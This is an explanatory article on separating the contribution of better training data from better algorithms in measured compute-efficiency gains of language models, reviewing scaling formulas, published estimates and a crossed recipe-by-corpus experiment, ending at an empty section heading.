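# How Much of Measured AI Training Efficiency Comes from Better Data

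## What a compute-efficiency gain is and where data enters it

Algorithmic progress in language models is the yearly fall in the amount of computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Despite its name, some of this progress comes from better training text, and not only from better algorithms, such as new network designs or new ways of adjusting a network during training. A model trained on well-chosen text needs less of it, and so less computation, than one trained on unfiltered web text. How much of the total comes from the text is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because researchers have mostly measured the total, using methods that weren't designed to separate its causes.

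### Training compute and performance

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The adjustable numbers inside the network that determine those probabilities are its parameters. Training runs text through the network, compares each prediction with the token that really follows, and nudges the parameters so that the error shrinks. Each token costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two for the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four for working out the corrections. Hence the standard approximation

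$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at about five times a year.

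In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, or corpus. In post-training, developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. According to Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), companies mainly scaled up pretraining until 2023, and in 2024 they began scaling up reinforcement learning too. Experiments on the contribution of data still mostly concern pretraining. Patel and Han, who ran one for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), warn that so many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning that progress in pretraining alone cannot show how fast AI as a whole will improve.

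Within pretraining, performance improves with compute in a regular way. The usual formula comes from a 2022 DeepMind study known by the name of its model, Chinchilla:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. E is the part of the error that no model could remove, since text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. When a developer divides compute between N and D in the best proportion, the formula collapses into a relation between loss and compute alone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, work it out from the Chinchilla constants:

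$$C = \frac{5.4 \times 10^{19}}{(L - 1.69)^{6.5}}$$

Because the exponent is 6.5, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 90 times the compute, and lowering it by a tenth takes about twice the compute. An improvement that looks trivial on a loss chart can therefore be equivalent to doubling the compute, and a small error in measuring the loss can produce a large error in the estimated compute saving.

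### The compute multiplier

An improvement in training shifts the curve of performance against training compute to the left, so a model reaches the same performance with less compute. The factor by which the curve shifts is the compute multiplier, which some papers call the compute-equivalent gain. In Amodei's example, a multiplier of 2 means that training a model to score 40% on a coding task costs $5 million instead of $10 million. He measures compute in dollars, so better chips and better use of them also shift his curve. The research literature mostly measures it in FLOP, so a cheaper chip doesn't shift the curve.

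Gundlach and colleagues give a definition that allows the factor to vary. Call the old way of training A and the new way A′. The multiplier is the function f for which

*A′ with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of A with compute C.*

If A needs 10^20 FLOP to reach some score and A′ needs 2.5 × 10^19, then f(10^20) = 4. The multiplier is a function of C because an improvement can save different factors at different compute levels. Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before 2017, with the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at a lenient loss target and 29 times less at a stricter one. Such an improvement is scale-dependent, and its multiplier means little unless the compute level is also given.

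Patel and Han measure the multiplier from real training runs. They train a reference model at several compute budgets, take its score at one of them, and find the smallest budget at which the candidate's curve reaches that score. The multiplier is the ratio of the two budgets. If the curves do not overlap within the tested range, the calculation requires extrapolating one of them, which makes the result weaker.

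Effective compute is training compute times the compute multiplier relative to a chosen starting point. For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of the starting year has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP. Software progress is the growth of the multiplier over time, from every cause except more computation. Forecasts of AI development rely heavily on both quantities. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for instance, extrapolates a benchmark trend to estimate how much effective compute advanced AI would require.

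### A residual with data inside it

Software progress is hard to observe directly, so researchers have inferred it from what compute fails to explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected some 230 usable models published between 2012 and 2023, with the parameters, training tokens, publication date and test loss of each. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which a token grows more valuable with the calendar:

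$$D_{\text{eff}} = D \, e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0)}$$

Y is the publication year, Y₀ a reference year and β′ the yearly rate of improvement. Parameters have a matching term. The publication year stands in for the architecture, optimizer and corpus, which the equation doesn't describe, so the yearly rates include whatever allowed a 2022 model to beat a 2018 model with the same N and D. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the growth that added labour and capital don't explain.

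This residual includes gains from better text, because D counts tokens regardless of their content. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their fit yields a figure for "data efficiency", but it combines the effects of a better corpus and of algorithms that learn more from the same corpus, so it does not measure the contribution of data alone.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), now considers the label "algorithmic progress" a misnomer and prefers "software progress", which includes data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, wants to add data as a third term alongside compute and algorithms. His best example is a pair of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to its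 training data. Millidge says he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence. Qwen3's corpus is both larger and better targeted, so the example doesn't separate the effects of size and targeting.

The distinction between more data and better data is the one that C = 6ND makes. Extra tokens cost extra compute, so a longer run on the same kind of text moves a model along its curve. Better text makes each token worth more and shifts the curve itself. Four kinds of improvement do this:

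- Filtering discards poor pages, by fixed rules or with a small model trained to recognise useful text.
- Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same passage, so that training does not spend compute on them again.
- Mixing sets the proportions in which web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources enter the corpus.
- Synthetic text is text that a model has written or rewritten for training, such as a web page recast as a worked exercise.

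Curation selects and arranges what people have already written. It consists of extracting clean text from raw web pages, filtering, deduplication and mixing. Everything else about training, including the architecture, optimizer, initialization and learning-rate schedule, is the model recipe. Changing only the corpus gives a data multiplier, and changing only the recipe gives a model multiplier.

Quantity and quality are less separate than the formula implies, because a corpus can run out. OpenWebText, a public corpus of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, holds about 9 billion tokens. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, one pass through it is enough to train a model with 450 million parameters, which takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Any larger run at that ratio has to repeat text. A bigger corpus of the same quality would save no compute below that level but might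 save a good deal above it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds a third factor, coverage, which means text that shows knowledge or skills absent from the existing corpus. Even flawless encyclopedia articles, for example, would teach a model little about building a spreadsheet.

### Why shares need logarithms

Compute multipliers multiply together, which makes it harder than it sounds to say what fraction of a gain came from data. In an invented example, over four years a new corpus gives a multiplier of 8 and a new recipe gives a multiplier of 2, for a total of 16. A training run that used to take 16 units of compute now takes 1, a saving of 15 units.

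If the developer changed the corpus first, the compute required fell from 16 units to 2, so data accounted for 14 of the 15 units saved, or 93%. If the recipe changed first, compute fell from 16 units to 8, and the new corpus then cut it from 8 to 1, so data accounted for 7 of the 15, or 47%. The improvements and the final compute are the same either way, so a sensible measure of contribution should not depend on the order.

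Logarithms do, because they turn multiplication into addition. A multiplier of 8 is three doublings and a multiplier of 2 is one, whichever comes first:

$$\text{data share} = \frac{\log 8}{\log 8 + \log 2} = \frac{3}{3 + 1} = 75\%$$

Ho and colleagues use the same arithmetic for the Transformer. They estimate its multiplier at about 7 and the total multiplier at about 20,000, so its share of the gains is log 7 / log 20,000, or roughly 20%. Dividing 7 by 20,000 would have given one of the field's central inventions a share of less than 0.05%.

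Annual rates also multiply. A 16-fold gain over four years is a factor of 2 a year, which is the product of 1.68 a year from data and 1.19 a year from the recipe.

The denominator is the sum of the two logarithms, which equals the logarithm of the combined gain only if the improvements do not interfere with each other. For example, the separate gains from the architecture and recipe changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the changes showed a gain of only 7.9. Corpus and recipe might overlap in the same way, so an experimenter also has to measure the combined gain and report any gap.

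### Loss and benchmark scores as yardsticks

Measuring a compute-efficiency gain requires a way to tell when two models perform equally well. Pretraining loss is the natural choice for changes of recipe. It takes little compute to calculate, varies smoothly, and reveals differences even between models that are too small to do anything useful. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs and Transformers on the same corpus and compared losses directly.

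That comparison fails once the corpus changes. A raw web crawl may be full of cookie notices and repeated menus, which are very easy to predict. A model trained and tested on that crawl can therefore show a lower loss than one trained and tested on a cleaned version, while knowing less about anything else. Cleaning the corpus improves the model but also makes the test harder. In the formula, E is a property of the text. Published fits of E for various web corpora range from about 1.7 to 2.0. Some of that spread is fitting error, but a difference of 0.3 is very large when reducing the removable loss by a tenth is equivalent to doubling compute.

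Testing every model on a third, fixed text only partly helps. Ho and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection long used to test language models. The results are comparable, but they favour whichever corpus most resembles the test text. Patel and Han therefore used the score on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They used loss only to find the best balance of parameters and tokens within a single corpus, where comparing losses is valid.

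Benchmark scores are noisy, so Patel and Han repeated the runs behind their scaling curves from several random starting points. Small models may also do no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, in which case there is no curve from which to estimate a multiplier. Results also depend on which questions a benchmark includes. The Pile, a corpus that contains a lot of scientific papers, code and legal opinions, ranked below the much smaller OpenWebText on OLMES. Patel and Han suspect that such material transfers poorly to general questions in English, and they expect coding tests to give very different multipliers.

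The share of an efficiency gain attributed to data therefore depends on the performance metric as well as the level of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that better data raises benchmark scores and usefulness in applications but probably doesn't improve perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss. If so, a study based on loss and a study based on benchmarks could report very different data shares for the same models, even if neither made an error.

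### Why the split matters

Most of the corpora that Patel and Han tested were curated from the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and there is a limit to how much anyone can gain by selecting from it again. Ideas for better recipes have no such obvious limit, though they may become harder to find. A forecaster who knew only the total rate of software progress would have no warning of a slowdown caused by data gains running out. In the invented case above, if the data gains stopped and the recipe gains continued, software progress would drop from a factor of 2 a year to 1.19, and the next four years would bring a total gain of 2 instead of 16.

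Data gains might instead speed up, at least for a while. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much past work on datasets consisted of trying a change, training a model and checking its score, which automated researchers could do. Forecasts have tended to leave out both possibilities. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* implicitly assumes that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress, and Forethought concedes that many forecasts of rapid AI self-improvement, including its own, extrapolate an efficiency trend that may be largely a trend in data quality.

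## What published estimates can and cannot contain

Published estimates of software progress run from about 2× to 60× a year. Some of that spread is noise, but the studies also measured different things, and some of their methods leave no room for data gains. A researcher who trains every model on one corpus will find no data gain, however much corpora have improved in the meantime. Four questions help in judging how much data improvement a published rate could contain:

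- What is the yardstick? Loss on a fixed text rewards training data that resembles that text, while a benchmark score rewards anything that helps a model answer the questions.
- Which models does the estimate cover? A sample that stops in 2023 can't include gains from the corpora of 2024 and 2025.
- Did the researchers hold the data fixed? If they did, the rate contains no data gain. If they didn't, the data gain is somewhere in the total, mixed with everything else.
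- Did they leave out distilled models? A distilled model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Counting only its own training compute makes it look extremely efficient.

### Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text

The usual starting point is the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, which gives the often-repeated total of 22,000×. Ho and colleagues count that total from 2014, the date of the earliest model whose training compute they knew, though people usually attach it to 2012 to 2023. They call the total a naive extrapolation and note that their dataset contains no directly observed gain of even 10,000×.

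Ho and colleagues describe algorithmic progress in their public summary as better architectures, optimizers and other algorithmic innovations. Their estimated rate of progress also includes data improvements, but only those that lowered the loss on Wikipedia articles and the newspaper text of the Penn Treebank.

Training on Wikipedia articles is an effective way to lower a model's loss on Wikipedia articles. Ho and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter re-creation of GPT-3, in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training data, while keeping its total size fixed, cut perplexity on the Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell from 2.11 to 1.72. In their fit, loss falls roughly as the twentieth root of compute, so the same drop would take about 60 times as much compute if nothing else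 changed. That equals about four years of algorithmic progress at the rate they estimate.

The choice of corpus can make an enormous difference on this benchmark, but the gain happens only once and has little to do with recent web curation. A filter that keeps clear explanations and removes product listings may help a model a great deal with science questions, but it will probably improve the prediction of Wikipedia articles much less, especially if the corpus already includes Wikipedia. Many of the early models in the sample trained only on the benchmark's own training portion, so they had no web text to curate. Ho and colleagues expect the change of training text to distort only a few results, such as GPT-2's, from the period when developers had moved to large corpora but did not yet routinely include Wikipedia. Nobody has measured how much web curation contributed to the 8-month figure,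 but there are good reasons to think it contributed little.

One output of the fit looks like a direct answer to the data question. It has separate yearly rates for effective data and effective parameters, with central values of about 0.9 and 0.06. Dividing ln 2 by each rate gives the doubling times:

$$T_{\text{data}} = \frac{\ln 2}{0.9} \approx 9 \text{ months}, \qquad T_{\text{parameters}} = \frac{\ln 2}{0.06} \approx 12 \text{ years}$$

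The fit gives only weak evidence of how much progress came through data and how much through parameters. Its estimates put nearly all of it in data, but the confidence intervals of both underlying time trends include zero. When one estimate goes up the other goes down, so the fit reliably estimates only their combined effect. Anson Ho, looking back at this result in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, calls it weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters. The data rate also doesn't separate better text from better algorithms.

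Ho and colleagues did exclude models that they knew to be distilled, so distillation should account for little of the rate.

### Rebuilding the total on a single corpus

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000× figure from its parts. They trained all their models on C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl, so their measurements include no gain from better data.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove one improvement from a model and measure how much more compute it then needs. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and a target loss of 5.3. Applying normalization before each layer's computation instead of after it cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The AdamW optimizer cut it by 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Learning-rate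 schedules made almost no difference. Including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, the total measured gain was under 10×.

That was so far below 22,000× that Gundlach and colleagues looked for improvements that depend on scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each. The reducible part of the loss scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Extrapolating the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, gives an advantage of 352×.

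The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between parameters and tokens. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most additional compute into larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction raised training efficiency 3.7× at 2023 compute levels, assuming that developers actually followed the two rules. The correction changes the number of training tokens but not their content, so it belongs to the model recipe rather than the data multiplier.

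All the remaining improvements come to 2.6×. Most of that is a literature estimate of 2× for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The reconstruction is then

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360$$

after rounding. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of its logarithm.

Gundlach and colleagues left data out of this product because they judged the literature figure, at most 3×, too uncertain to include. They left out a figure of 1.68× for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, for the same reason. The 3× comes from DataComp-LM, a 2024 comparison of training corpora, in which most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency. DataComp-LM also reported a gain of 10× for its own new corpus, so the 3× describes the spread among older corpora and sets no upper limit on what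 curation can achieve.

When the 3× gain from data is included, data's share of the total depends heavily on the compute scale and the baseline model. For small models, Gundlach and colleagues multiply a measured gain of 7.9× by 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for data and about 1.6 for tokenizers, which gives roughly 76×. Data accounts for 25% of the logarithm of that total. If the same 3× multiplies the 3,360× gain estimated for 2023 compute levels, the data share is only 12%. With an early Transformer as the baseline instead of an LSTM, the 3,360× shrinks to about 9.6× and the data share rises to 33%. These figures assume that the data multiplier stays at 3× at every scale, which the experiments did not test. For progress since 2019, the early Transformer is the more sensible baseline, because language-model developers had already switched to Transformers by then.

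*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses these results to argue that the 8-month halving is largely an artefact. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 simply because training runs get larger, a method that compares models by date will record a tenfold algorithmic improvement, even if nobody has improved an algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers. These gains inflate the model share and make the data share look smaller.

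### The leftover factor of 6.5

Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves an unexplained factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues mention data selection as only one possible explanation. Errors in the scaling exponents, better tokenizers and a long tail of small innovations could also account for it. If all of it came from data, data's share of the 22,000× would be log 6.5 / log 22,000, or 19%. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, has since corrected readers who took the factor to be the contribution of data. Fogelson says the team does not claim that data must account for it, and that its calculation, which uses loss, does not explain improvements in capability more broadly.

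The published figures support Fogelson's view. In the abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930×, which would leave a gap of only 3.2. The revision to 3,360× doubled the gap without any new measurement of data. The total is also very sensitive to the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that difference by 25% either way, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The gap would be 45 at the low end, and there would be no gap at the high end.

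Even the choice of starting year changes the gap. The 22,000× runs from 2014, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' total covers 2012 to 2023. A halving every 8 months for 11 years would give about 93,000×, and the gap would be a factor of 28. A gap that depends this much on the assumptions can't serve as a measurement. Both totals also concern loss, which may miss much of what better data does.

### Rates measured on benchmarks

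Estimates based on benchmark scores can include far more of the gain from better data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few benchmarks stay useful for long, because early models score near zero on the hard ones and later models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. The researchers therefore fitted a difficulty for each benchmark and a single capability score for each model, which let them compare models that had taken different tests.

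They then related the capability score S to training compute C:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

The slope k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k they compared models of different sizes within the same family, where the algorithms and data were the same. They then used that slope to work out b for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, compute needs fell by a yearly factor of

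$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Because the data is held fixed within a family, it does not affect k. Differences between developers' corpora, or between last year's corpus and this year's, are counted in b. The 6× estimate therefore includes data improvements, to the extent that they raise benchmark scores, along with better algorithms and some of the gains from post-training. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to 50× a year, because only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough observations to estimate the slope.

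Ho and colleagues (2025) dropped distilled models from the main analysis because the compute spent on the larger model doesn't appear in the smaller model's total. With distilled models included, the rate came to about 5× a year, so known distillation does not seem to explain the result. But developers often don't disclose distillation. The researchers think OpenAI's o3, for example, could have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. They also think many recent models were probably trained on synthetic data, but they could not tell how much. Excluding distilled models did not remove gains from data filtering or mixing.

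Some of the apparent progress could come from training data chosen to raise benchmark scores. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant and is small compared with the frontier's yearly growth of 0.55 units. The test would detect tuning to particular benchmarks but not the effect of training text that helps with exam-style questions in general, since such text would raise scores in both groups.

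*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated a slower rate of software progress, about 3.5× a year, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. It used a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. These tasks mostly involve software, so the estimate would reflect better code in the training data more than, for example, better encyclopedia text.

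Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) reports the fastest rates. Scher divided an index that averages ten benchmarks into capability levels. For each level, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to their compute against release date. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median across levels, and about 60-fold in an average that used Scher's own weights. Rates for single levels range from 2× to 30,000× a year, so neither summary figure is firm. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

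Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can reach a capability with less compute once some model has reached it. This should be faster than progress at the frontier, because developers who are catching up can use the leading model to write training text. Scher deliberately keeps distilled models in the sample because he sees no principled reason to exclude help that developers will use by default. That is fair for estimating how soon a dangerous capability will take little compute to reach. But it makes the rate harder to use for splitting software progress into its sources, because the rate includes savings that depended on somebody else's larger training run.

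Scher checks the trend against two Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on benchmarks. It did so as a reasoning model, generating a long chain of thought before answering, which takes more compute per answer. Before post-training, the two models scored about the same, so post-training and longer reasoning do not explain the whole saving. The comparison does not show how much of the remaining saving came from the training corpus.

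Readers of the post objected that developers tune newer models more heavily to benchmarks and that benchmark questions leak into training text over time. Scher accepted both as important limitations. Either effect would look like a data gain in his results without making models more capable.

Benchmark studies can also estimate differences between developers, but this doesn't isolate the effect of data. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, with one term for the release date and another for the developer. They attribute 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, and find that shared progress and proprietary techniques matter more away from the frontier. A corpus that everyone can download would contribute to the date term, while a private corpus would contribute to the developer term, along with the developer's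 private algorithms.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough example of how much better data could contribute to gains on a benchmark. The open project nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about 1/600 of the cost. The suggested factors are 6 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for faster code, 5 for better learning algorithms and 8 for better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, so the data share of that reduction is log 8 / log 40, or 56%. The author, who has no experience of training language models, guessed the factors to show that the total was plausible.

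### Whether data can account for the total

Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI brings these estimates together. His best guess, including post-training, is that software progress is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with different attention and position encoding, but Ho doubts that such changes can explain so large a gain.

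He suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and finds the best case for this in Beren Millidge's essay. Developers have moved from barely curated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars a year on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue. The spending is good evidence that developers expect data to improve their models. It is weaker evidence about pretraining efficiency, because some of the money goes to reinforcement learning environments and a dollar figure can't be converted into a compute multiplier.

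Ho gives most weight to synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 30 to 40 times less training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, even though DistilBERT could not have been made without it. Ho warns that counting only the smaller model's compute inflates estimates of software progress.

He isn't convinced, though, because studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. This is evidence against distillation as the main cause, but much weaker evidence against better data in general, since those studies didn't exclude gains from curation and couldn't identify all the synthetic text.

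In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, recipe improvements since the early Transformer come to about 10× at 2023 compute levels, and probably to a few times more at the scale of DeepSeek-V3. The largest data multiplier they cite is the 10× from DataComp-LM. Together, these still leave a factor of thousands between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 unexplained. Data multipliers could be far larger than the cited comparisons found, but it seems more likely that software progress did not run at 10× a year for the whole period. Ho himself thinks progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training. If it did, extending the current rate back to 2019 is a mistake.

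The other explanation Ho considers is scale-dependent algorithms, and he expects both these and better data to matter. In favour of data, he notes that models improved a good deal over the past year although training compute grew little. Algorithms that help only at larger scale can't explain that improvement, but either better data or better post-training can.

The table below compares the estimates. Its last column lists the kinds of data improvement that each method could capture, but does not show how much of the rate those improvements explain.

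| Estimate | Yardstick | Yearly fall in compute | Data improvement it could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | Mainly text that resembles the test text; known distilled models excluded |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on C4, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× | None: one corpus throughout, and no data factor in the total |
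| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6× (range 1× to 50×) | Curation, undisclosed synthetic text and text aimed at benchmarks; known distilled models excluded |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of tasks completed | 3.5× | Any data that helps with mostly software tasks |
| Scher | Index of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted) | Curation, synthetic text, text aimed at benchmarks, and distillation |
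| Anson Ho for Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement from the published estimates | 10× (2× to 50×) | All of these, and data for post-training |

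## Splitting the gain by training old and new recipes on old and new data

Estimates from released models can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the corpus, because developers improved both at the same time. An experiment can separate them by training the combinations developers skipped, such as a 2019 recipe on a 2025 corpus. The smallest version of this crossed design trains two recipes on each of two corpora, and the four results are enough to measure the data multiplier, the model multiplier and the gain from making both changes at once.

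Patel and Han ran a larger version in September 2026, with seven recipes and seven corpora. At 10^19 FLOP, they found a 12.0-fold saving from newer data and a 3.7-fold saving from newer recipes. Data's advantage is smaller than their headline suggests, and the two savings overlap considerably.

### Steps of the experiment

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one openly published recipe and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Between those two models, developers changed how models encode word order, where and how models normalize their internal signals, which activation function they use, and how their initial parameters are set. Developers also improved optimizers and learning-rate schedules. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to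 select web pages likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han then removed some differences they did not want to measure. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer (a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens), a context length of 2,048 tokens and a batch of 262,144 tokens per training step. This makes the runs easier to compare, but it also excludes any gain from better tokenizers or from recipes designed for long documents.

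The five compute budgets were 10^17, 3.16 × 10^17, 10^18, 3.16 × 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP. For each pairing of recipe and corpus, Patel and Han varied the model size at every budget and kept the balance of parameters and tokens that gave the lowest loss on that corpus. Without this step, a recipe could look bad because its model was the wrong size. This balance may not give the highest benchmark score, but choosing it is reasonable and applies the same rule to every pairing.

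They count compute as 6ND and leave the embedding parameters, which convert tokens to and from the network's internal numbers, out of N. The omission is noticeable in models this small. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^17 FLOP is enough to train about 29 million parameters, but a network 512 numbers wide would need another 26 million to turn its final state into probabilities for 50,257 tokens. The uncounted compute is a larger share of the total in smaller models, so the multipliers probably overstate the savings somewhat. The omission should affect the data and recipe gains in much the same way.

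The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and a poor choice can hide the advantage of a good recipe. Patel and Han searched for the best peak rate at five anchor points, covering three model sizes and two ratios of tokens to parameters, and fitted a formula to the results. The recipes share the formula's two exponents, but each has its own constant. They made an exception for OLMo-2 because its developers had already published settings for small models. They checked at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP that their chosen rates were at or near the best.

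Finally, they scored the models on OLMES, plotted score against compute, and read the multipliers off the curves. Each point comes from runs with at least three random seeds, which fix random choices such as the initial parameters. A data multiplier of 12.0 at 10^19 FLOP means that training on the 2025 corpus took only about 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP to match the score reached with 10^19 FLOP on the 2019 corpus. The new recipe took about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP to match the old one.

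Counting from the first budget at which the new curve reaches the old score can make the multiplier too large, because noise can produce a lucky score at a small budget and so an early crossing. Patel and Han estimated the effect of noise with a parametric bootstrap. They simulated new scores with the observed scatter, repeated the whole calculation on them and recorded how much the multipliers varied.

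### From "3.24 times more" to a data share

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Yearly multiplier (one standard deviation either way) | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| New corpus only | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) | 12.0 |
| New recipe only | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) | 3.7 |
| Both, measured together | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | about 15 |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | about 1.9 | about 44 |

Patel and Han's headline is that 3.24 times more of the efficiency gain came from data than from models. That figure is 12.0 divided by 3.7. But a ratio of multipliers doesn't compare contributions. Had the recipes brought no improvement at all, their multiplier would have been 1, and the same calculation would have credited data with "12 times more" of a gain for which it was wholly responsible. With logarithms the result is

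$$\text{data share} = \frac{\log 12.0}{\log 12.0 + \log 3.7} \approx 66\%$$

So data contributed about twice as much as the recipes. Data's share of the gain falls to 59% if each yearly rate is set to the end of its interval that lowers the share most, and rises to 72% at the opposite ends. These intervals cover one standard deviation, so the true values could plausibly fall outside them, and they reflect only the noise in the scores. Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger because they could tune only a few settings.

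The yearly rates of 1.51 and 1.24 are the sixth roots of 12.0 and 3.7, so they depend only on the first and last vintages, not on the years between. A different choice of corpus for 2019 or 2025 would change the data multiplier directly. Patel and Han say that the results are quite sensitive to which recipe and corpus represent each year.

The joint gain is a bigger problem for the 66%. A yearly factor of 1.57 over six years comes to about 15, while 12.0 times 3.7 is about 44. Noise in the joint measurement doesn't explain the gap, since the interval of 1.49 to 1.65 a year gives a total of 11 to 20. The limits of the tested range don't explain it either, because with a gain of 44 the combined model would have matched the 2019 baseline at about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP, well above the smallest budget.

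If each separate multiplier describes one change from the 2019 starting point, a developer who switches to the new corpus first saves a factor of 12, and the new recipe then adds only a factor of 1.25 to reach the joint gain of 15. In the other order, the new recipe saves a factor of 3.7 and the new corpus adds about 4. Data's share of the logarithm of the joint gain is 92% in the first order and 52% in the second, for an average of 72%. All three figures are above half, which gives some support to the view that data mattered more at this scale. But the split depends on the order, even with logarithms, because the two separate gains don't multiply to give the joint gain.

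### Why scores can add while multipliers do not multiply

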